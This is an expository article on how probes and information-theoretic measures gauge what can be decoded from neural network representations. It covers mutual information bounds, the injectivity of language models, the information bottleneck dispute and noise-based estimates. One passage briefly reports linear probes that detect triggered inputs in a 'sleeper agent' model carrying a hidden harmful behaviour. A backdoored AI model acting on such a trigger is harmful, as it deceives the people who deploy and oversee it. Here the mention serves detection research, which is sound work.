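# Measuring how easily information can be decoded from neural network representations

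## What it means for information to be present, decodable or used

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a series of steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for an input is its representation of that input. In a language model, each layer produces one list, often thousands of numbers long, for every word or piece of a word. The numbers are unlabeled, so finding out whether a layer distinguishes nouns from verbs, or true statements from false ones, requires a way to infer that property from the numbers.

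Decodability is how easily one can predict a property from a representation. A representation can contain information that is hard to decode, and the network may not use information even when it is easy to decode.

### How a probing experiment works

The usual tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict a property from the representations of a network whose weights stay fixed. The name goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which fitted simple classifiers to the layers of two image-recognition networks. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, traces work on language slightly further back, to two 2015 papers that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, which are fixed lists of numbers representing individual words.

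Suppose the property is part of speech. The researcher starts with sentences in which people have labeled each word as a noun, a verb and so on, runs the sentences through the network, and saves the representation of each word at one layer. The network's weights don't change during this step, so researchers call the network "frozen". The result is a set of pairs, each containing a representation and its correct label.

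The researcher then picks a type of probe. The most common is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the representation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the totals into a probability for each label. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write it as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the representation, W and b are learned, and g converts the totals into probabilities. Nonlinear probes add one or more layers. The researcher trains the probe on some of the pairs and scores it on the rest, because a probe with enough weights can memorise its training examples without learning anything general. Repeating this at every layer shows how well the information can be decoded at each point in the network. Li and Subramani (2025) did this for 25 language models and six languages, using both linear and nonlinear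 probes to predict each word's dictionary form and its inflection. They found that word identity is encoded linearly mainly in the early layers.

A probe's score is hard to interpret on its own. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8. Whether that is high or low depends on the type of probe, the examples used to train it, and how well the same probe would do with a simpler input, such as the word without its context. He also observes that probing papers describe good scores as signs of "readability", "usability" or "quality", often without defining these words.

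### Measuring information in bits

Accuracy counts correct answers and ignores how confident the probe was. Information theory offers a finer scale. The starting point is entropy, which measures how uncertain a property Y is before anyone has looked at the representation:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero. Sixteen equally common labels have an entropy of four bits.

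Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a representation R, it is I(Y;R) = H(Y) − H(Y|R), where H(Y|R) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once R is known. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example that seeing whether there is smoke reduces uncertainty about whether there is a fire. The definition does not account for how hard it is to work out Y from R, so it describes what an ideal reasoner with unlimited time could learn.

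A probe gives an upper bound on H(Y|R), which nobody can observe directly for a real network. If the probe assigns probability q to the correct label, its loss on that example is −log₂ q, and the average of these losses is its cross-entropy. A probe that assigns the true probability to every label given R has a cross-entropy equal to H(Y|R), and any other probe has a higher one. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) point out in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that H(Y) minus the probe's cross-entropy is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information.

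Suppose Y is noun or verb with equal probability, so that H(Y) is 1 bit, and R is a single number, 0 or 1, that matches the label 90 percent of the time. The uncertainty about Y that remains given R is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so R carries about 0.53 bits about Y. A probe that always predicts the label R indicates is right 90 percent of the time. If it reports 90 percent confidence, its cross-entropy is about 0.47 bits and it recovers the full 0.53. If it is overconfident and reports 99 percent, its accuracy is the same but its cross-entropy rises to about 0.68 bits, which would suggest that R carries only 0.32 bits about Y.

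For comparison, Pimentel and colleagues put the entropy of English part-of-speech tags at 3.61 bits. Their best probe on BERT, an early and much-studied language model, brought the remaining uncertainty down to 0.23 bits. (On a finite test set such figures are estimates, and the guarantee holds only for the true averages.)

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

With these definitions it is possible to separate three statements about a network and a property. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, give a formal version of each:

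- **Present.** The mutual information between representation and property is above zero. This is a fact about the representation and the property alone, whoever is trying to read it.
- **Decodable.** Some decoder in a stated family predicts the property with an error below a stated tolerance. Change the family or the tolerance and the verdict may change too.
- **Used.** Changing the property changes what the network outputs. This is a claim about the network's behaviour and requires an intervention to test.

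If a probe predicts new labels better than guessing does, the information is present. Failure is harder to interpret because, as Su and Zhang note, the representation may lack the information, the probe may be too weak, or the experiment may have too few examples. They tried to recover how fast a drone was approaching or receding from representations of short video clips, and the best correlation between prediction and truth was 0.08. With their data, the test could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.6 or higher, so they could conclude almost nothing about the representation from the probe's failure.

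Information can be present in a message without being decodable in practice. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted coded messages. These have high mutual information with the sender's plans, since unlimited computation would break the code, but a reader with ordinary resources learns almost nothing from them. Hewitt makes a similar point in *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* by comparing a prime of the form 2ᵏ − 1, where k is given, with "the next prime after it". Both descriptions specify exactly one number, but Hewitt's intuition is that we know the first prime and not the second, because finding the second still requires a search.

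### Two representations of the same bit

Encryption is an extreme case, and a much smaller example is more useful for comparing measures. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent fair bits, and let Y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. Representation A consists of X₁ and X₂, and representation B also includes Y.

| X₁ | X₂ | Y | Representation A | Representation B |
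|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) |

Y has an entropy of one bit, and A and B each determine Y completely, so each has one bit of mutual information with Y. Mutual information doesn't distinguish them, but Y is easier to decode from B because a linear probe only has to copy the third entry.

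A linear probe on A can get at most three of the four rows right. It computes a score w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + b and outputs 1 when the score is positive. The scores for (0, 1) and (1, 0) add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1). To get every row right, the first sum would have to be positive and the second zero or less, which is impossible because they are equal. A probe that can also multiply the two entries together can get all four rows right, because Y = X₁ + X₂ − 2X₁X₂. How much easier it is to decode Y from B than from A therefore depends on what the decoder can compute, so a measure of decodability has to make some assumption about the decoder.

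*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in a real network, a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to tell black pieces from white ones reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy. When the researchers instead labelled each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, linear probes reached 99 percent. The two labellings are related by an exclusive-or with whose turn it is, because a piece is black if it belongs to the player about to move and that player is black, or if neither is true. The representation contained the board position in both cases, but whether it looked easy to decode depended on how the researchers labelled the pieces.

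### Decodable information that the network does not use

A property can also be easy to decode and make no difference to the output. Su and Zhang give a minimal case in which a representation holds two independent numbers and the classifier's output depends only on the sign of one of them. A probe can decode the other number perfectly, but changing that number never changes the output. Yetman's example is a street map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available at the printing works, though nobody uses that information to find their way.

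One way to test whether a network uses information about a property is to change the property and see whether the output changes, as in Su and Zhang's definition. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, instead removes the information about the property from the representation, leaving everything else unchanged, and checks whether the network then does its task worse. These tests can give different results. If the network has a second copy of the information elsewhere, its output may still respond to the property even though editing this one layer has no effect. Harding's test is more relevant to claims about a particular layer, though removing one property cleanly is difficult in practice.

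Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, ran a test of this kind on small networks that had learned to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could recover the nesting depth from the representations, with a correlation of 0.67 on the harder versions of the task. Deleting the directions that the depth probe relied on did not reduce accuracy on those versions. Blocking the single attention link through which a closing bracket retrieves its opening partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a randomly chosen link cut it by 1.4 points. However, further interventions suggested that the depth and distance directions do help determine where that attention link points, so the network may still use depth even though deleting the probe's directions did not reduce accuracy.

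Larger models show similar gaps. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks down a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model, into many separate features. Switching off features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped up to 27 percent of the model's outputs. Switching off the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 percent, and switching off random features flipped 1 percent. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on a model's final layer picked out the correct answer for 74 percent of the questions the model had answered wrongly, compared with about 2 percent by chance.

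Decodability is still worth measuring, although it should not be mistaken for use. Hewitt argues that people often adapt a network to new tasks or build it into larger systems, so information that is easy to extract matters whether or not the original network relied on it. Decodability can also be enough for detection. Barez and colleagues describe linear probes on a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger sets off. The probes separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly.

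### What the literature already contains

By April 2020, at least two papers had proposed ways to measure decodability. Xu and colleagues' paper, from February 2020, defines V-information, the reduction in uncertainty that a decoder from a chosen family can achieve. Voita and Titov measure the codelength needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the representations. Pimentel and colleagues cite both papers in the April 2020 passage where they write that ease of extraction is not trivial to turn into a measurable quantity and that "we know of no attempt to do so". A footnote to that sentence names Xu and colleagues as a possible exception. The quotation can easily give the impression that language-processing research has published nothing on the subject, as is sometimes said, but its main purpose was to urge others to do the work more rigorously.

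Measuring ease of decoding has since become an ordinary part of the field. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) describes probing as different from ordinary classification because it aims to quantify the "easiness to decode". No method is standard. Current proposals rely on the best decoder one can train, Shannon information with added noise or limited precision, simple probes with controls, a stated family of decoders, the cost of learning a decoder, geometry, or the network's own later layers. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) connects the geometric approach to linear decoding. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still recommend separate checks, including control tasks, probes no more complex than necessary, and repeated runs with different random seeds.

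## The view that the best available decoder measures the information

One way to score a representation is to train the best possible decoder and report how many bits it recovers. Pimentel and colleagues made the main argument for this approach in 2020. Researchers often describe probing as measuring how much a representation encodes about a property, and mutual information is the standard mathematical definition of "how much". It depends only on the representation and the property, so researchers who disagree about what makes a probe simple can still estimate the same number. It also gives them a reason other than taste to trust one probe over another.

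### Why a better probe gives a better estimate

Write p(y|r) for the true probability of label y given a representation r, and q(y|r) for the probability that the probe assigns. The probe's expected loss at r splits into two parts:

−Σ p log₂ q = −Σ p log₂ p + Σ p log₂(p/q)

The term −Σ p log₂ p is the uncertainty about Y that remains once r is known. The term Σ p log₂(p/q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise. Averaging over all representations gives

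H_q(Y|R) = H(Y|R) + KL

where H_q(Y|R) is the probe's cross-entropy. Putting this into the definition of mutual information gives the lower bound mentioned earlier, with KL as the gap:

I(Y;R) = H(Y) − H_q(Y|R) + KL ≥ H(Y) − H_q(Y|R)

For the overconfident probe described earlier, KL was 0.68 − 0.47 = 0.21 bits, which is exactly how much it understated the information.

H(Y) and H(Y|R) do not depend on the probe. Of two probes trained on the same representation, the one with the lower cross-entropy therefore has the lower KL divergence and gives the closer estimate of the mutual information, regardless of its size. This contradicted the usual advice to prefer simple probes.

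In the exclusive-or example, a linear probe on representation A can do no better than give each label a probability of 50 percent, which recovers no information. A probe with a hidden layer can recover the full bit. The rule uses the larger probe's result, which correctly shows that A contains one bit about Y but therefore gives A and B the same score.

### Has the probe "just learned the task"?

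A common worry about large probes comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. When a probe scores well, the representation may encode linguistic structure, or the probe may have "just learned the task." Their results on ELMo, an early language model, gave this worry some support. A probe with one hidden layer identified parts of speech with 97.3 percent accuracy, but the same kind of probe reached 92.8 percent on a control task that gave each word a random label.

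Pimentel and colleagues call the distinction between a probe that reads information from the representation and one that learns the task a false dichotomy. The probe's only input is the representation, so learning the task means learning which labels go with which representations. Its true cross-entropy can never fall below H(Y|R), the entropy of the labels given the representation, so a powerful probe can only find information that is already there, including some that a weak probe misses. If the representation had nothing to do with part of speech, even an enormous probe could do no better on new words than predict from the overall frequency of each label.

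Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction using the same equation, rearranged as H_q(Y|R) = H(Y) − I(Y;R) + KL. A probe's cross-entropy can be low because the representation contains a lot of information or because the probe closely matches the true probabilities. Suppose one representation leaves 0.2 bits of uncertainty and its probe has a KL of 0.3 bits, while another leaves 0.4 bits and its probe has a KL of 0.1 bits. Both probes have a cross-entropy of 0.5 bits, even though the representations contain different amounts of information.

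The two arguments are compatible. A strong probe can't produce a false positive about a single representation, apart from chance errors on a finite test set. A comparison between representations can still mislead, because the difference in scores may come from the probes. Many probing studies compare layers or networks this way.

### Why a layer can be as informative as the sentence

Even perfect probes would leave a deeper problem. The data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, states that processing data cannot add information about anything else. For any function f,

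I(Y; f(R)) ≤ I(Y;R)

Anyone who has R can compute f(R), so f(R) can't contain any information that R doesn't. Processing often loses information, as rounding a number does, but a reversible step loses none.

Pimentel and colleagues apply this to a whole sentence S and the sequence of representations R that a network computes for its words:

1. The network computes R from S, so I(Y;R) ≤ I(Y;S).
2. If no two sentences produce the same R, then R determines S. Some function maps the representations back to the sentence, so I(Y;S) ≤ I(Y;R).
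3. Both inequalities can hold only if I(Y;R) = I(Y;S).

The representations therefore contain exactly as much information about part of speech as the original text. The same is true of any other property, and of any layer that gives every sentence a distinct representation. A network with random weights also preserves all the information if it keeps sentences distinct, so we cannot use mutual information to show that training made grammar easier to decode.

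The argument assumes that BERT never gives two different sentences, or two positions in a sentence, the same representation. The 2020 paper calls this assumption mild and notes that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors. Vectors drawn at random from a continuous distribution would have zero probability of coinciding. But a network computes its vectors, and the counting argument would apply equally to a network that mapped every sentence to the same vector, so the assumption has to be justified by something about how real networks work.

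### The proof that language models keep inputs distinct

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove a result about decoder-only transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2 and most current language models. "Injective" means that different inputs always give different outputs. They prove that, with probability one, any two different prompts up to a fixed maximum length give different final-layer representations of the last token (a token is a word or piece of a word).

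The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their representations as a function of the network's weights. Each component of the network is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so this function is either zero for every setting of the weights or zero only on a set of measure zero. A random draw from a continuous distribution has zero probability of landing in such a set. The proof rules out a distance that is always zero by constructing one setting of the weights that separates the prompts, for example by making an attention head focus almost entirely on the position where they first differ.

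That covers a network with random starting weights. The paper's proof extends to training because a step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of possible weights but cannot squeeze a region with positive volume into one with zero volume. The probability of a collision is therefore still zero after any finite number of steps. Someone could create a collision deliberately, for instance by giving two tokens the same starting vector, but ordinary training would not produce one.

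Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models, including versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. They compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found none. They then took the ten prompts with the closest representations, added every possible next token to each, compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found none. In Llama 3.1 and Mistral, the closest pairs they examined were mostly pieces of code that differed only in blank lines at the end.

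The theorem replaces the 2020 counting argument with a proof about actual network components, but it doesn't cover BERT, the network in the 2020 experiment. BERT reads the words on both sides of each position, and the theorem is about models that read from left to right. A similar proof for BERT seems plausible. For left-to-right models, the 2020 assumption is false when applied to individual words. The model gives "love" the same representation in "love is blind" and "love is kind", because it has not yet reached the word that differs. The argument still works for the whole sequence of representations, because that sequence identifies the sentence.

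Computers also store numbers with limited precision. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) found no collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or when representations were rounded to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a modest number of collisions, mostly in deeper layers. He extends the theoretical result to each layer separately, but notes that the guarantee about training does not cover common practices such as clipping gradients and updating weights at low precision. Still, the experiments suggest that collisions are at least very rare in practice.

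### Distinct representations can still be hard to read

Nikolaou and colleagues turned their result into a method for recovering text. Starting with the first token, their program runs candidates from the vocabulary through the network, keeps the one whose representation matches, and moves to the next position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's representations, taking 28 seconds on average. Trying candidates in random order took about 3,900 seconds.

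The program needs the network's weights and the representation at every position, and an ordinary probe has neither. The paper proves that the last representation alone identifies the whole prompt, but leaves efficient recovery from it to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise separates the existence of a single correct answer, which injectivity guarantees, from the difficulty of computing it efficiently.

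If the text determines a property and the representations at every layer identify the text, then every layer contains the information about that property. A probe that fails to decode the property therefore hasn't failed because the layer lost the information, and comparing layers requires measuring how hard the property is to decode.

Unlimited decoders cause a similar problem when researchers test whether a network uses information. One method, causal abstraction, compares a network with a proposed algorithm by changing corresponding parts of each and checking whether the outputs change in the same way. Researchers find the corresponding parts by training a reversible function called an alignment map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if this map can be arbitrarily complex, then under assumptions that include injectivity, any algorithm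 for a task matches any network that solves the task.

They tested this with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the model should continue with "Juana". With a complex map, the proposed algorithm matched a 410-million-parameter model almost perfectly at every stage of training, even before training began, although the model started to learn the task only around step 3,000. Simpler nonlinear maps reached a perfect match later in training, and linear maps came close only once training was complete. Training therefore made the relevant information accessible to simpler maps, but the complex map's results did not show this change because its match was almost perfect from the start.

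### BERT and fastText in eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues still wanted to know how much BERT's representations add to a simple baseline. They define a control function c, which deliberately discards part of a representation, and measure the gain:

G = I(Y;R) − I(Y;c(R)) = H(Y|c(R)) − H(Y|R)

The data-processing inequality guarantees that the true gain is never negative. In the main comparison, c identifies the word behind a representation and replaces the representation with that word's fastText vector. FastText gives each word the same vector in every sentence, so the gain measures what the context adds. In practice, one can train a probe directly on the fastText vectors.

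The paper compared multilingual BERT, a single network trained on many languages, with separate fastText vectors for each language. The two tasks were to label a word's part of speech and to label the grammatical relation between two connected words, known as a dependency label. The second task depends more on context, since "love" is the subject in "love is blind" but the object in "greed can blind love". Each estimate came from training 50 probes with different numbers of layers, widths and other settings, choosing the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data, and measuring its cross-entropy on a separate test set.

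The table gives the remaining uncertainty about part of speech and the estimated gain on each task. Figures are in bits, with the gain as a percentage of H(Y) in brackets.

| Language | Part of speech: left with BERT | Part of speech: left with fastText | Part of speech: gain | Dependency labels: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.13 (3.1%) |
| Czech | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 (0.5%) | 0.17 (4.1%) |
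| English | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 (4.4%) | 0.55 (12.2%) |
| Finnish | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.10 (2.2%) |
| Indonesian | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 (−0.8%) | 0.36 (8.6%) |
| Korean | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 (8.8%) | 0.36 (8.7%) |
| Marathi | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 (4.4%) | 0.26 (6.5%) |
| Tamil | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 (−3.5%) | 0.06 (1.6%) |
| Telugu | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 (−0.1%) | 0.23 (6.2%) |
| Turkish | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 (−4.2%) | 0.05 (1.2%) |
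| Urdu | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 (2.8%) | 0.30 (8.0%) |

BERT beat fastText on part of speech in only five of the eleven languages. It did better on dependency labels in all eleven, but the largest gain was about 12 percent, in English.

Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so context can add little information about it. The authors estimate that, once the word is known, only about 0.26 bits of uncertainty remain in English and 0.06 in Finnish. They warn that their method tends to underestimate these figures when data are scarce. A small gain on this task may still reflect how little context matters for it, and they conclude that part of speech is a poor test of what BERT adds.

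### How the estimated gain can be negative

The true gain can't be negative, but the estimate is a difference between the cross-entropies of two imperfect probes. Substituting the earlier equation for each gives

estimated gain = true gain + KL(fastText probe) − KL(BERT probe)

In Basque, the estimated gain was −0.06 bits. Since the true gain is at least zero, the BERT probe's KL divergence must have been at least 0.06 bits higher than the fastText probe's, setting aside sampling error in the test set. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative results to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from limited data. But the amount of data alone doesn't explain the pattern. Marathi had the smallest training set, with 2,997 words, and a positive gain, while Finnish had 162,584 words and a negative one.

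The positive estimates have the same weakness. Each probe gives a lower bound on the information in its own representation, but the difference between two lower bounds does not bound the difference in information, so the English gain of 0.16 bits could be too high or too low.

The problem is even clearer with another of the paper's baselines, the one-hot vector, which identifies a word by putting a 1 in that word's position and 0 everywhere else. A fastText vector depends only on the word, so it cannot contain more information than the one-hot vector. Yet in Basque the fastText probe left 0.29 bits of uncertainty about part of speech, while the one-hot probe left 0.80. FastText did better in all eleven languages, on both tasks. As the authors explain, a probe on one-hot vectors can only guess at words that were not in its training data. The half-bit gap in Basque therefore shows how much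 easier it is to learn to decode the information from fastText, a difference that mutual information leaves out by definition.

### What a perfect probe would measure

Better probes would remove these errors, but they would also remove any reference to the network. If every representation identifies its sentence and the baseline identifies only the word W, the true gain is

I(Y;S) − I(Y;W) = I(Y;S|W)

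BERT does not appear in this formula. The formula measures how much the rest of the sentence reveals about the property once the word is known, so any other network that met the assumption would give the same answer. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and conclude that a perfect probe is a way to learn about language, not about the representations.

They also acknowledge that BERT may make grammatical information easier to extract, and that their measure misses this. Counting a probe's layers would not fix the problem, because a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if the layer is wide enough. A decoder may also exist without being learnable from a reasonable amount of data. Two of them, Pimentel and Cotterell, later developed a measure that depends on the number of training examples. Their paper, *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*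 (2021), acknowledges that the 2020 analysis covered only the limit of unlimited data. The 2020 paper ends by recommending that researchers define ease of extraction separately and study it instead of probe size or total information.

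## Attempts to keep Shannon information by adding noise, bins or uncertain weights

Mutual information treats a representation as infinitely precise, so an ideal decoder can exploit a difference in the thousandth decimal place. Several groups have tried applying Shannon's formula to a less precise version of the representation, hoping that the remaining information is easy to decode. Much of this work concerns I(X;R), the information that a representation R carries about the network's whole input X, but the same methods apply to information about a property Y.

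### Why the exact value is infinite or constant

A trained network usually computes the same representation every time it receives the same input. Suppose X is a random number between 0 and 1 and a neuron outputs R = X/2. The first eleven binary digits of R give the first ten binary digits of X, or ten bits of information. Each further digit adds another bit, and there is no last digit, so I(X;R) is infinite. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the mutual information is also infinite in networks with continuous inputs and neurons that apply a function such as tanh, which maps every number to the range from −1 to 1.

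With a finite list of inputs, I(X;R) is finite but never changes. In the formula I(X;R) = H(R) − H(R|X), the second term is zero because the input determines the representation, and the first term equals H(X) if no two inputs share a representation. For 4,096 equally likely inputs, I(X;R) is then 12 bits at every layer, before and after training. *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation* (2019) notes that for almost all weights this holds even when the layer is a single neuron.

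Information about a property with finitely many labels is finite, because it can't exceed the label entropy H(Y). But it is the same at every layer that keeps inputs distinct, by the reversibility argument in the previous section.

### The information bottleneck dispute

According to information bottleneck theory, a good representation should keep the information that helps to predict the label and discard the rest. It should minimise I(X;R) − βI(R;Y), where β sets the weight of the second term. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, aimed to observe this during training. They used a small tanh network with 12 binary inputs, giving 4,096 possible patterns, and layers that narrowed from 12 neurons to 2. To get finite, changing values for the information, they divided each neuron's range into 30 equal bins and calculated the information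 from the bins.

Their plots showed two phases. Information about the label rose quickly, then information about the input fell over a much longer period. They called the second phase compression, attributed it to the randomness of training on small batches of examples, and believed it was "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting".

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the plots with the original code and then changed one thing at a time. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, a common function that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, information about the input rose throughout training. When they trained tanh networks on the whole dataset at every step, which removes the randomness, compression still appeared. Compression also failed to track performance on new data, since tanh networks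 trained on 30 percent of the data compressed while overfitting, and some linear networks performed well without compressing.

They traced the rise and fall in binned information to the bins themselves, using a single neuron that computes tanh(wX) for a normally distributed X. When w is small, every output is near zero and falls into a few central bins. As w grows, the outputs spread over more bins and the binned information rises. When w is very large, nearly every output is close to −1 or 1, so only two bins are occupied and the binned information falls to about one bit. Weights usually grow during training, so the binned information rises and then falls.

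Goldfeld and colleagues agreed that the exact information could not have changed, but they argued that the plots showed inputs from the same class moving closer together, since binned information falls when points cluster. They also found that tanh was not the only cause, because a linear version of the network clustered its inputs too. When they trained the tanh network with a penalty that kept its weights close to orthonormal, the compression almost disappeared, and accuracy was 98 percent, compared with 97 percent without the penalty.

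*Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) reports that the original authors contested the critics' estimates during peer review. It also reports seeing both phases with a different estimator. But if a deterministic network keeps its inputs distinct, any estimator that shows a fall in information must be blurring the representation somehow. Schwartz-Ziv's later thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), includes the clustering explanation in its account of the debate.

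### Binning the activations

Binning replaces R with the list of bins that its entries fall into. Because the input determines the bins, the information equals their entropy:

I(X; bin(R)) = H(bin(R))

The researcher has to choose how wide the bins are and where they start.

Suppose a neuron receives four equally likely words, two nouns and two verbs. Early in training its outputs are −0.28 and −0.12 for the nouns and 0.12 and 0.28 for the verbs. Late in training they are −0.96, −0.84, 0.84 and 0.96. The exact information about the input is two bits both times, because the four outputs are always different. The binned information depends on the number of equal bins between −1 and 1:

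| Bins | Bin width | Early | Late | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 0 bits | 1 bit | rises |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2 bits | 1 bit | falls |
| 20 | 0.1 | 2 bits | 2 bits | none |

With three bins, all the early outputs fall in the middle bin. With ten, each early output has its own bin, but late in training the two nouns share one bin and the two verbs share another. A probe that checks whether the output is above zero separates nouns from verbs perfectly at both times, so none of the three trends reflects a change in how well a linear probe can perform. The gap between the classes did change, which would matter if the outputs could be read only approximately.

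Real networks gave similarly inconsistent results. Saxe and colleagues spaced the bins evenly over each neuron's input instead of its output, and compression disappeared from most layers of the tanh network. At full machine precision, the information stayed at 12 bits in most layers. In wide layers, even very coarse bins can leave nearly all inputs distinguishable. Goldfeld and colleagues used only two bins per neuron on a network that classified 10,000 images of handwritten digits, and the binned information was close to its maximum at every layer throughout training.

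A small experiment from an AI safety research sprint had the same problem. The team trained 20 networks to return the first bit of a five-bit sequence and 20 to return an arbitrary but fixed bit for each sequence. They expected networks trained on the arbitrary function to resemble one another more, since memorising a table leaves fewer ways to do the task. To compare two layers, they divided the mutual information between them by their joint entropy, and counted two activations as identical if they differed by less than a small tolerance. Otherwise, any two layers that keep all 32 inputs distinct would get a perfect score of 1, whatever the networks had learned. The networks trained on the arbitrary function seemed to share slightly more information, but the plots were noisy and the team drew no firm conclusion. They later said they had picked such thresholds more or less at random and that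 the choice could have mattered a lot.

Binning also doesn't limit what a decoder can do with the bins. In the exclusive-or example, any bins that separate 0 from 1 leave one full bit about Y in both representations, A and B, so binning can't show that Y is easier to decode from B, which includes Y itself.

### Adding noise to the activations

Another way to hide the later decimal places is to add random noise Z to the representation:

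I(X; R + Z) = h(R + Z) − h(Z)

where h is differential entropy, the version of entropy for continuous variables. Here the arbitrary choice is the amount of noise. Saxe and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. If X has a standard normal distribution and the noise has a variance of 1, the value in the middle carries ½ log₂(1 + w₁²) bits. With w₁² = 15, that is 2 bits. Dividing w₁ by √5 and multiplying w₂ by √5 leaves every output of the network unchanged, but the information falls to 1 bit.

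Goldfeld and colleagues dealt with this by making the noise part of the network, adding it to every hidden neuron during both training and measurement. A network that shrank its representations would then lose accuracy. Small amounts of noise did little harm. On handwritten digits, the network made about 50 errors without noise, 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and 2,200 with a standard deviation of 0.5. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) draws the same distinction between noise in the network and noise in the measurement.

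The amount of noise still affects the answer. In their one-neuron example, information falls under low noise as inputs from the same class merge. Under high noise, those inputs were indistinguishable from the start, and information rises as the two classes move apart. The method also needs many samples. For one small network, their theoretical guarantee required 4 billion, though they used 4 million after checking that more made no difference. The number required grows exponentially with the number of neurons, which rules out using the method on layers with thousands of neurons.

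Noise added only for measurement never reaches the next layer, so a later layer can score higher than an earlier one. This violates the data-processing inequality, which is a flaw in an estimate of mutual information. But a measure of decodability has to allow such increases, because information can be easier to decode from later layers.

Adding noise distinguishes A from B. If noise flips each entry with a probability of 10 percent, A retains 0.32 bits about Y and B retains 0.65. B retains more partly because it has a spare copy of Y. A representation with three copies of X₁ and three of X₂ retains at least 0.69 bits, more than B, yet a linear probe can read Y from it no more easily than from A. The amount of information that survives noise therefore measures how robustly a representation stores information rather than how simple a decoder can be.

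### Treating the weights as random

Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, blur the weights instead. They choose one distribution over weights, P, before seeing the training data, and another, Q, afterwards. They then look for the Q that minimises

E_Q[loss] + β KL(Q‖P)

The KL term is the information in the weights, and β sets how much extra loss is acceptable in exchange for specifying the weights less precisely. If both distributions are normal and P is very broad, the best Q adds noise n to the trained weights w, with a covariance proportional to βF⁻¹. F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a small change in the weights alters the network's predictions. Weights that matter little therefore get a lot of noise. The effective information in a layer is what survives:

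I_eff(X;R) = I(X; Rₙ), where Rₙ = f_{w+n}(X)

and f is the function that computes the layer.

An advantage of this is that the amount of noise depends on what the network can tolerate. However, F often has no inverse. In the two-weight network above, predictions depend only on the product w₁w₂, so some changes to the weights don't affect the predictions and would receive unlimited noise. A narrower P limits the noise, but then the result depends on the width of P. Achille and colleagues call this freedom "akin to a choice of unit in measuring information". But a different P, Q or β might not rescale every result by the same factor, as a different unit would.

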